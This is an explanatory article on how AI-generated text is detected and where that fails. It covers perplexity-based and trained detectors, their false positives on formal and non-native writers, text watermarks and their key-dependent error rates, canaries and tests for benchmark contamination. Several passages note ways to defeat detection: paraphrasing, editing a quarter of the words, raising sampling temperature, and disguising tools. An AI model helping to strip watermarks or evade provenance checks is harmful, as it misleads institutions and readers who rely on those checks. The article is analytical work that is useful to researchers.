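Perplexity makes the recipe look much more machine-like than the story. The ratio ℓ / h, which Binoculars would compute if its two models were identical, correctly ranks the story as more machine-like, as does Fast-DetectGPT. The human-written recipe uses the rarer word twice as often as the model would, while the machine-written story always uses the model's first choice.

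But if the person had used the common word 95% of the time, as a careful writer of standard recipes might, the ratio would fall to 0.66, below the story's. Normalization corrects for how predictable the subject is, but the writing of a person who follows convention closely can still look machine-generated.

### Giving the detector the prompt

Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tested how access to the prompt affects detection. They had a Llama 2 chat model summarize news articles, then ran detectors on the summaries with and without the prompt, which included the article. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

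Average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.474 without the prompt, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.998 with it. Binoculars, using smaller models than usual, went from 0.877 to 0.999, which suggests that its baseline had compensated for much of the effect of the missing prompt, but not all of it.

These gains are probably inflated, because Taguchi and colleagues supplied a prompt only for the machine texts. Including the source article makes almost any summary of it more predictable, so the extra context itself helped separate machine texts from human ones.

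Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, ran a fairer comparison on reviews of scientific papers by giving the detectors parts of the reviewed paper as context for both human and machine reviews. For reviews that newer models such as GPT-5 wrote from a basic prompt, detection rose from 46% to 60% with average log-probability and from 72% to 75% with Fast-DetectGPT, but did not improve with Binoculars.

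The context also increased false positives. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 9.5% of the reviews that people wrote and a model then polished, up from 4.6% without the context. A competent human review is also more predictable to a model that has seen the paper. The context makes the numerator more accurate, but the human term must be conditioned on it too.

### First reported accuracy

The original papers reported these results, on the models and data of their time:

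| Method | Source of the machine texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR, using ranks (Gehrmann and colleagues) | GPT-2 and Heliograf, a news-writing system at *The Washington Post* | AUROC 0.87 |
| Average log-probability (Mitchell and colleagues) | Five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX | AUROC 0.83 for news, 0.82 for Wikipedia text, 0.95 for stories |
| DetectGPT (Mitchell and colleagues) | The same five models | AUROC 0.97, 0.92 and 0.97 |
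| Fast-DetectGPT (Bao and colleagues) | Five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX | AUROC 0.99 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Bao and colleagues) | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | AUROC 0.93 |
| Binoculars (Hans and colleagues) | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Over 90% detected at a false positive rate of 0.01% |

In the tests on five models, the detectors used the model that had written the text as the reference model, an advantage they seldom have in practice. When Bao and colleagues tested DetectGPT with a substitute model on texts from ChatGPT and GPT-4, its AUROC was only 0.72.

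AUROC is also a poor measure of the risk of false accusations, because it averages over all thresholds, while a school or journal needs one with very few false positives. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC was often uncorrelated with the detection rate at false positive rates below 1%, so they reported detection at a fixed, low false positive rate.

None of these scores is a likelihood ratio, despite the resemblance to the ideal test. Binoculars, for example, divides one average surprisal by another, whereas a likelihood ratio divides one probability by another. Before using a score of 0.73 in Bayes' rule, someone therefore has to measure how often comparable human and machine texts score around 0.73.

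### Written by the model or learned from it

The ideal ratio can also be large because the text was in the training data. Koike and colleagues prove that, for an idealized model that exactly reproduces the frequencies of its training texts, this ratio is also the best test of whether a text was in that data. If a text appears k times among N training texts and has probability q under human writing, the ratio is k / (Nq), the number of copies divided by the expected number.

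Real models don't reproduce those frequencies exactly, and many are trained on most of their data only once. But Koike and colleagues found that methods that did well at one task tended to do well at the other. Binoculars, which was designed to detect machine writing, did best at both tasks of the methods they compared.

Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, wrongly placing it well within the range for machine-written text. Hans and colleagues consider this score consistent with how the detector works, since a model that has memorized the Constitution is likely to produce it.

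### Trained classifiers

SPADE, the detector that Jiang and colleagues developed, tries to supply both terms of the ratio. It learns two artificial prompts, c(machine) and c(human), from labeled examples of each kind of text. These are strings of numbers that the model reads in place of words. One model then scores the text after each prompt:

score = ln p(x | c(machine)) − ln p(x | c(human))

This has the form of the ideal test, but one learned prompt has to represent all human writers and another has to represent all uses of machines. SPADE's average AUROC was 0.98 on EvoBench, a collection of texts it had not trained on. Plain log-probability reached 0.82, while the normalized scores from Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars reached about 0.73, so normalization does not always improve detection.

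Other trained classifiers don't use a model's probabilities for the text at all. They learn to separate human from machine writing using whatever patterns distinguish the examples. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how they trained Pangram, a commercial detector:

1. They collected about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before machine-written text was common, and held back 4 million for testing.
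2. For each human document in the training set, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same topic and of similar length. For a restaurant review, the prompt might specify the restaurant, the star rating and the number of words. Without such matching, the classifier could learn to recognize topics or lengths instead of authorship.
3. They trained a first version, ran it on more of the human documents and looked for ones that it wrongly flagged.
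4. They added these false positives and new mirrors of them to the training set, trained again, and repeated the process until it stopped helping.

The extra rounds reduced the false positive rate on the held-back documents from 2.29% to 0.02%. In 2024, Emi and Spero reported 99% accuracy on 1,976 documents, with machine texts from eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2.

This approach replaces the human term with millions of actual documents, and its main assumption is that the disputed text resembles them. Emi and Spero tested that assumption by leaving all email out of the training set, and the classifier then flagged 0.8% of the publicly released Enron emails. Pangram, describing its own method, argues that a language model's familiarity with the Declaration of Independence can't mislead such a classifier. The method does remove that cause of error, but a classifier can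 still make mistakes for other reasons.

A classifier's score often looks like a probability, and under ideal conditions it is one, but only for the mixture of texts in its training set. If s is a perfect classifier's score and half its training texts were machine-made, then

s / (1 − s) = Λ(x)

A score of 0.99 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of 99. If one in 100 of the essays a teacher receives is machine-made, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 99 gives even odds, so an essay with this score has a 50% probability of being machine-made. Pangram's training set also contains a deliberate excess of difficult texts, so its proportions don't match those of any school or journal.

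Recent versions of Pangram measure the extent of AI use in a document instead. The model card for version 3.3, which Pangram released in May 2026, describes an "AI assistance score" between 0 and 1. According to a Pangram guide, a result of 50% means that half of the document contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing, not that there is a 50% chance that a machine wrote it.

Separating AI assistance from AI authorship is difficult in practice. Saha and colleagues had models expand a reviewer's main points into full reviews, and Pangram 3.0 labeled 93% of the newer models' reviews "AI" rather than "Mixed". Pangram 4 reports its confidence as high, medium or low, which "is not a calibrated probability estimate", according to its model card as quoted in eesel AI's *Pangram 4*.

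## How often perplexity-based detectors are wrong, and about whom

The detector Binoculars identified 99.5% of machine-written scientific abstracts in one 2026 test and a median of 2.5% in another. The tests differed in the models that wrote the abstracts, the instructions given to those models, and how many false positives the detector produced. False positive rates vary just as widely, because some people write far more predictably than others.

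### Abstracts rewritten by 23 models

The low figure comes from Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before chatbots were common, and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one. The model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. For each detector, Nakajima and Mizuno set a threshold that flagged 1% of 5,000 other human abstracts. The shares of rewrites caught at that threshold include:

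| Model that rewrote the abstracts | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer (2026) | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Median of all 23 versions | 4.3% | 2.5% |

Flagging 1% of texts at random would also catch 1% of the rewrites. At the median, Fast-DetectGPT is only 4.3 times as likely to flag machine text as human text. For GPT-5, it was about ten times as likely to flag a human abstract as a rewrite, so a flag was evidence for a human author.

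A looser threshold would not have helped much. The median AUROC was 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.67 for Binoculars, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rewrites are probably hard to detect because their facts, names and numbers still come from a person, and the human texts they are compared with are polished prose.

### Why other tests look better

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, ran the same two methods on older English benchmarks, using Llama 3 models to compute the scores. Both methods had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on the three parts of DetectRL and 0.84 on RAID.

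The age of the models explains part of the gap. RAID includes text from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which is easier to recognize than most current output. But rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest of the 23 versions in the PNAS test, were among the hardest to catch. The way people used the models also matters. In DetectRL, the two methods had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 for text written from a direct prompt, but about 0.91 after paraphrasing and 0.88 to 0.89 after small alterations.

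The high figure for Binoculars comes from *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on abstracts. Binoculars caught 99.5% of those written by ChatGPT, so it can detect machine-written abstracts, but it also flagged 4.7% of those written by humans. On RAID, it caught 80% of machine-written texts with a false positive rate of 10.9%. On M4, a more varied collection, it caught 44% with a false positive rate of 1.8%.

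In the same tests, Fast-DetectGPT caught between 0% and 9% of machine texts and flagged under 0.4% of human ones. Its 2% detection rate on RAID is compatible with the AUROC of 0.84 that Bao, Ren and colleagues found there, because a detector can rank texts fairly well but still miss nearly all machine texts if its threshold is too strict.

Detectors also perform worse outside English. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them in eight languages on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Chinese models. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, Fast-DetectGPT scored 42 and Binoculars 60 on F1, which combines false flags and misses. Labeling every text human would score 33. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, these scores correspond to catching roughly 9% and 30% of the machine texts.

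Some probability scores work better. Bao, Ren and colleagues put a generic sentence before each text, presenting it as an AI assistant's response. They then measure how much more probable the text is under an assistant model with that sentence than under the model's base version without it. The sentence partly makes up for the missing prompt. Averaged over their benchmarks, the method detected 82% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

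### Commercial detectors

Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. It describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on how much the surprisal varies through a text, and Pangram and Originality.ai as trained classifiers. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from a basic prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, and another 297 when given five passages by an author to imitate.

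| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Missed, basic prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Missed, imitation | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. Imitations of scientists were the hardest to catch, and each detector missed about a quarter of them or slightly more. Even if a detector wrongly flagged none of 495 independent passages, its true false positive rate could be up to about 0.6%. These passages are not fully independent, since each author supplied five.

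Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used a larger sample in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran GPTZero on applications to an American master's program, including three years of essays from before ChatGPT could have had much effect. GPTZero gave 0.1% to 0.3% of those essays a high-confidence "AI written" verdict. But each applicant submitted five essays, and 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants had at least one flagged this way.

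The result depends even more on which verdicts are counted. Pangram labeled at least one essay "AI" for 0.2% to 0.5% of these early applicants. If "Mixed" verdicts also count, the range is 6.3% to 11.9%.

Pangram also had very few false positives in the PNAS test, flagging one of the 5,000 human abstracts. But it labeled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human. Even so, a flag was about 1,000 times as likely on a Muse-Glimmer rewrite as on a human abstract, or nearly 200 times as likely if the true false positive rate is at the top of its 95% confidence interval. The absence of a flag was almost no evidence that an abstract was human rather than rewritten by Muse-Glimmer.

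Using more detectors does not solve this problem. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate classifier for each of the 23 model versions, each with a false positive rate of 1%. Flagging an abstract if any one classifier flagged it caught nearly every rewrite, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the classifiers' errors were independent, it would have flagged about 21% of them.

Some disputed flags involve text that a person wrote and a model then edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags are errors if the rules allow such editing. By contrast, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites were still detectable after being run through tools that disguise machine text.

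### Formal writers

Smirnov (2026) argues in *Amplifying, Not Learning* that detectors systematically flag fluent, formal human writing. The main experiments use ELECTRA, a small language model that Smirnov trained as a classifier. It gave the median formal essay by a native English-speaking student a machine score of 99.5%, while machine texts generated at a high temperature typically scored around 10.5%.

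Smirnov attributes this to "typicality", by which he means predictability under a language model. In information theory, however, an extremely predictable text is outside the typical set. At equal lengths, 74% to 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 had a lower perplexity than the median text by a professional human writer. A detector that looks for predictability will therefore misclassify the most polished human writers as machines.

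Two interventions support this explanation. Raising the temperature made 86 of 100 previously caught machine-written texts pass as human. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers, without changing their content, raised their machine scores by 0.15 to 0.21. Corrections to clean news articles had almost no effect, so editing alone did not cause the increase.

ELECTRA doesn't calculate perplexity, and GPT-2's perplexity didn't explain which essays ELECTRA flagged once Smirnov controlled for length. Smirnov instead finds that ELECTRA's internal representation of a text already contains a measure of predictability before the model is trained as a detector. A simple classifier using the representation from before that training had an AUROC of 0.75 on texts from unfamiliar models, compared with 0.83 for the fully trained detector.

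When Smirnov matched human and machine texts on this internal measure, the trained detector's AUROC on unfamiliar models fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Its AUROC stayed at 0.99 on news texts of a kind it had trained on. The detector had therefore learned other cues, but they helped little against unfamiliar models.

Smirnov also tested perplexity-based scores directly, asking how often a formal human text looks more machine-like than an informal one. A score with no preference would be at 0.5:

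| Score | How often the formal text looks more machine-like |
|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.907 |
| GLTR, using top-ranked words | 0.870 |
| Average surprisal | 0.675 |
| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

The first three use only how predictable the text is, so they leave out the probability that a human would write it, which the likelihood ratio also requires. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT compare the text with the model's predictions at each point, and they do not penalize formal writers.

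Smirnov also used a copy of GPT-2 trained on human writing to supply the missing human term. The AUROC for distinguishing machine texts from human ones rose from 0.838 to 0.992 against *New York Times* articles and from 0.805 to 0.907 against formal student essays.

### Does fairness cost detection?

Smirnov also makes the stronger claim that no detector can be fair to formal writers and still catch text from unfamiliar models if predictability is both the only signal that carries over to those models and the reason detectors flag formal writers. None of six types of remedy, including penalties during training and removal of the predictability signal, avoided this trade-off. To catch 90% of texts from unfamiliar models, ELECTRA had to flag 69% of formal human essays from a collection it had not trained on. Within a familiar domain, it had to flag 13%.

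There is also a proof, but it assumes that the detector's verdicts on human texts depend only on one measure of predictability. For such a detector, choosing a detection rate fixes the threshold, which in turn fixes how many formal writers it flags. A detector that uses any other useful cue can avoid this constraint, but whether such cues work on new models has to be tested.

Smirnov's survey of 56 public detectors found a correlation of −0.85 between fairness and detection of text from unfamiliar models. This is weaker evidence of a tradeoff than it looks, because Smirnov excluded 20 detectors that were poor at both, which tends to make a correlation more negative. One detector also came within 0.005 of meeting both of Smirnov's standards. Another, built on a larger Llama model, wrongly flagged 61% of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold. At a stricter threshold, it wrongly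 flagged 16% and still caught 90% of machine texts.

Newer results are hard to reconcile with a universal trade-off. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models who wrote a text. In a collection of texts that included student essays, news and academic writing, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human texts and caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. Pangram 4.1 flagged no human texts and also caught 97%. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, but the Gemini result does not depend on Pangram's technology.

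Most of these benchmarks are public, so their texts may be in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested the detectors on 200 stories that postdate their training, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, though nobody could confirm who wrote them.

Smirnov allows one exception to the trade-off, for detectors trained on labeled formal human writing. Pangram's developers do something similar when they retrain on false positives. In Smirnov's test, this kind of training reduced false flags on formal essays only from 68% to 42%, and training on one group could increase false flags on another.

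A weaker form of the trade-off may still hold. The version of Pangram in the PNAS test almost never flagged human scientists' writing as AI-generated, but it missed four in five rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. That version of Pangram was built before Muse-Glimmer came out in August 2026, since Epoch AI was already using the detector in June.

### The US Constitution

In 2023, GPTZero labeled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". According to Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023), another detector, ZeroGPT, gave a similar verdict, and passages from the Bible were also misclassified. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, explained that models have seen the Constitution so often in training that they tend to produce similar text. Hans and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the mistake Binoculars made. The Constitution's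 low perplexity does indicate a connection between the model and the text, but the model learned from the text instead of writing it.

Suppose the Constitution, a standard apartment lease and a chatbot's essay all have a perplexity of 4. The Constitution is predictable because the model memorized it, the lease because lawyers reuse the same clauses, and the essay because the chatbot favored probable words. A detector that uses only perplexity must classify all three the same way. An early printed copy would show that a chatbot didn't write the Constitution, and a comparison with other leases would show that the lease's wording is standard.

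Formulaic writing can cause false positives even when the text has not been memorized. Smirnov's detector flagged 72% of scripted dialogue passages that were not in its own training set. It flagged informal human answers at nearly the same rate whether they were in that set (4.5%) or not (4.9%).

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias concerns people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. After an AI system helped revise the essays, the average fell to 11.6%. Schnell cautions that these results may not apply to current detectors.

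Some later findings are more favorable to detectors. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, though successful graduate applicants may have better English than most test takers. Smirnov's detector, when set to catch 90% of familiar machine texts, flagged about 0.1% of exam essays by non-native speakers, compared with 8% of formal essays by native speakers.

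In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic and professional documents that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT. Average log-probability flagged 99.8% of them, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and Binoculars 0.0%. Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores to between 0 and 1 and set every threshold at 0.5, so the extreme rates reflect the threshold as much as the writers.

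Their comparison of the same documents before and after editing is more informative. After native English speakers professionally edited the texts, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose to 31.6%, while that of MAGE, a trained classifier, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. More native-sounding English therefore did not consistently reduce false positives.

A more basic problem for writers in less common languages is that institutions may use detectors made for English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh. After the researchers set thresholds using human writing in Kazakh, detectors based on a model's probabilities flagged only 0.6% to 1.4% of human passages, but they missed much of the machine-generated text.

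### A thousand essays

Take again a batch of 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. Several of the error rates above would lead to these results:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| 90% | 40% | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| 90% | 69% | 90 | 621 | 13% |
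| 4.3% | 1% | about 4 | 9 | 32% |

The last row uses Fast-DetectGPT's median from the PNAS test. The 40% is the share of formal student essays that ELECTRA flagged when Smirnov set its threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. At that threshold, ELECTRA would catch more than 90% of texts from familiar models, so up to 100 flags, or 22% of the total, could be correct. With a stricter threshold that caught exactly 90% of those texts, it flagged 5.5% of the formal essays. The 69% applies when ELECTRA has to catch 90% of texts from unfamiliar models.

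A detector can therefore have a false positive rate of 1% for one group and 40% for another at the same threshold. If 90 of the 900 honest students write formally, the detector will wrongly flag about 36 of them and about 8 of the other 810. The overall false positive rate will be about 5%, but the formal writers, who are a tenth of the honest students, will receive about four-fifths of the false accusations.

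## Watermarks and other patterns fixed in advance

Perplexity-based detectors make mistakes largely because nobody knows the distribution of human writing. A developer can avoid needing it by making a secret random choice before the model writes and letting it influence the text. The choice serves as a specification fixed in advance. Text written without the secret can match it only by chance, and we can calculate the probability of a chance match from how the developer made the choice.

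### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a watermark that favors a different random set of tokens at every position. For each new token:

1. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, as usual.
2. A program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
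3. A random number generator starts from that number and puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a green list. The rest goes on a red list.
4. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and samples a token.

Adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling. Suppose that after "I really like" the words "music" and "gravel" are green. Their combined probability was 35% in the earlier example, and a δ of 2 raises it to 80%. "Chocolate" drops from 45% to 14%. The lists change at the next position, so no word is favored throughout the text.

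The watermark has little effect where the model is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a probability of 99% after "Barack" and is red, the model will still write it 93% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens, which would sometimes make "Barack Obama" impossible to write.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. The null hypothesis is that whoever produced the text knew nothing about the lists. Each token then has a probability γ of being green, so for G green tokens out of T:

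z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value.

### 130 green tokens out of 200

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each position and 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green. We would expect 100 by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. So z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2, and the one-sided p-value is about 1 in 100,000.

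We calculated this p-value without needing to know how people write. It is roughly the share of possible keys under which this text would have looked at least as green, and that share doesn't depend on whether the prose is formal or the writer is a native speaker. The US Constitution, for instance, was written before the key existed, so its framers can't have favored the key's green words.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on 200-token texts by OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with half the vocabulary green and δ set to 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens. With a threshold of z = 4, the test caught 98.4% of them, at a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of around 30,000. If one essay in 1,000 carried the watermark, the odds that a flagged essay was watermarked would be about 30 to 1. Testing a million unmarked essays would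 still produce about 30 false flags on average.

### Repeated, predictable and edited text

The calculation treats each token as an independent coin toss, which is wrong for repetitive text. With a fixed key, "Obama" is either always green after "Barack" or always red. Suppose one such pair occurs 20 times in a 200-token human text. For half of all keys, the second token of the pair is green all 20 times, which raises the overall chance of a false flag at z = 4 from about 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 700.

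Counting each distinct pair only once largely solves this problem. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a variation in which the lists depend on several preceding tokens. This also helps, because longer sequences repeat less often, but changing one token then changes the lists for several tokens after it, which makes the watermark easier to remove.

Predictable text causes missed detections. In the OPT test, most of the texts the detector missed had given the model little choice of words, and these were typically copies or near copies of human writing it had memorized. If a watermarked model recited the Constitution, the output would carry hardly any trace of the watermark.

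A watermark in a long text can survive light editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text with no red tokens and an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens. Each change can turn at most two tokens red, the new one and the one after it. At least 600 tokens therefore remain green, and z is still at least 6.3. A complete paraphrase, however, replaces most of the token choices that carried the watermark.

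### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text runs a tournament among likely tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes a version with m secret keys. The program draws 2ᵐ candidates from the model's next-token distribution, so the same token can appear more than once. It then gives each candidate a value of 0 or 1 for each key by hashing the key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate. Candidates compete in pairs. In the first round, the candidate in each pair with the higher value under the first key advances, with ties broken at random. The second round uses the second key, and so on until one candidate is left.

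Suppose the program draws "chocolate" and "music", and the key assigns them values of 0 and 1, so the program writes "music". Another key could just as easily have favored "chocolate", so averaged over all keys, each word keeps the probability the model gave it. The green-list method doesn't guarantee this, because boosting half the vocabulary can make an unlikely word like "gravel" more common on average.

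The detector averages the values of the tokens in the text. The average should be near 0.5 without the watermark and higher with it. Predictable text is again a problem because if one token has a probability of 99%, both candidates will be that token 98% of the time, and the key then can't affect which token is chosen.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version on two open models. The watermark affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. Detection on computer code was close to chance.

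### Which providers watermark text

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, according to Nemecek and colleagues. The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated text since August 2, 2026, with a grace period until December 2 for systems already on the market, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide with a version of SynthID-Text, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The watermark covers all text from Claude models launched on or after August 2, and by November 8 Anthropic also listed two older models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, as watermarked.

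On October 5, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would watermark text too. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers using OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on in any country.

The detector for OpenAI's method, textGrain, computes a number Y for each token. If the text is unrelated to the key, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), the test statistic is the sum of −ln(1 − Y) over the text. Each term averages 1 in unmarked text, so the sum for 200 tokens should be around 200, with a standard deviation of 14.

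Rijo reports that OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics, and it fell to 17% when 25% of the words changed.

### Testing without the key

Outsiders can't run these tests, because the keys are secret. OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organizations access to its detector. Anthropic promised a public detector, but Desyatirikov had no access to it and tried to find the Claude watermark from the outside.

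One test for a watermark had Claude write a sentence ending in a chosen number, then complete it with one of four words. A watermark should make the preferred word depend on the digits just before it. Ten versions of the test found no sign of this in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. In a redesigned version, the share of one word in Fable 5.1's answers varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit, compared with 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, neither of which was watermarked at the time.

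An open model with no watermark varied by 59 points in the same test, so variation alone isn't convincing evidence of a watermark. Without a key, the null hypothesis has to specify how the model would choose digits if it had no watermark, which is as hard to predict as human writing. Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic began listing Sonnet 5 as marked. Sonnet 5's variation on the same prompts rose from 12 to 47 points, in a pattern that closely matched Fable's. Haiku 4.5, also newly listed as marked, still showed almost no variation, and Desyatirikov can't explain why.

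### Good keys and bad keys

Even when the tester has the key, the p-value is an average over all the keys the provider might have drawn, but the provider draws one key and uses it for everything. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example. If 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider that draws one of those 10% has a rate of 10%.

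Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 random keys for each of several watermarks, with thresholds meant to give a 1% false positive rate. The green-list method's rate was below 1% on average, but on the worst collection of texts, 14.7% of its keys flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked passages. A key flags too many unmarked passages if its green lists happen to include many common word pairs, since these pairs recur across human texts. For textGrain, which they had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report, the worst figure was 4.5% of keys.

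A stricter threshold fixes this. If the average false positive rate over all keys is at most 0.0025%, no more than one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would by itself push the average over 0.0025%. At this threshold, none of the 1,000 keys had a false positive rate above 1.5% for any watermark the threshold could be applied to, and the green-list method still caught 99.3% of 1,000-token marked texts. The text with 130 green tokens would also be flagged, since its p-value is about 0.001%.

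The fix doesn't work for the main SynthID-Text detector, which uses a learned score instead of a simple average. No formula gives the distribution of that score for unmarked text, so developers set the threshold on a sample. Dao and colleagues set it for 1% false positives on ordinary web pages, and the detector then flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code, on average across keys. They suspect that Google and Anthropic use such a detector but can't confirm it. If they do, their watermarks have the same weakness as perplexity-based detectors, since the error rates depend on how closely the disputed text resembles the sample.

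Trying many keys also produces false matches. If a provider gave each of a million customers a separate key, about ten of those keys would mark at least 130 tokens green in a 200-token text by chance. Anthropic says its watermark identifies no user or organization, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can check how it assigns keys.

### Canaries and exposure

The same reasoning can show what a model was trained on. A canary is a random string that somebody plants in training data to test whether a model memorizes it. For example, a developer could draw a nine-digit number at random and add the sentence "The locker code is 604918275" to the data. After training, the developer computes the model's probability for the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers and ranks the numbers from most to least probable.

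Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure of the result, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019):

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the planted number ranks first out of a billion, its exposure is log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits. If it ranks thousandth, the exposure is about 20 bits.

The null hypothesis is that the canary had no effect on the model. In that case every rank is equally likely, because the developer drew the number at random, so the probability of an exposure of at least e bits is about 2⁻ᵉ. An exposure of 30 bits therefore has a p-value of about one in a billion. This holds even if the model assigns higher probability to some numbers, such as 123456789, because a random draw will almost never pick them. It might not hold if the developer chose a memorable number by hand.

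Scoring a billion sentences takes a lot of compute, so people often estimate the canary's rank. Comparing the canary with 999 random alternatives can show an exposure of at most 10 bits. Anyone who plants 100 canaries and reports only the highest exposure should subtract log₂(100), or nearly 7 bits, to correct for picking the highest.

### The order of benchmark questions

Someone has to plant a canary beforehand, but many datasets already list their examples in a random order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) uses this order to check whether a model has trained on a benchmark, a public set of test questions. Such training, called contamination, makes the model's test results look better than they should.

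Suppose the order of the questions in the published file is arbitrary. If a model was not trained on the file, the published order should be no more likely than any shuffle to get the highest probability. To test this, we join the questions together as published, compute the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence, and do the same for 999 random shuffles. If the published order is the most probable of the 1,000, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. Oren and colleagues get smaller p-values by splitting the benchmark into parts, comparing the published order with shuffles in each, and combining the results. Their test could detect contamination in a model of only 1.4 billion parameters with only 1,000 questions, even when the benchmark appeared just a few times in the training data.

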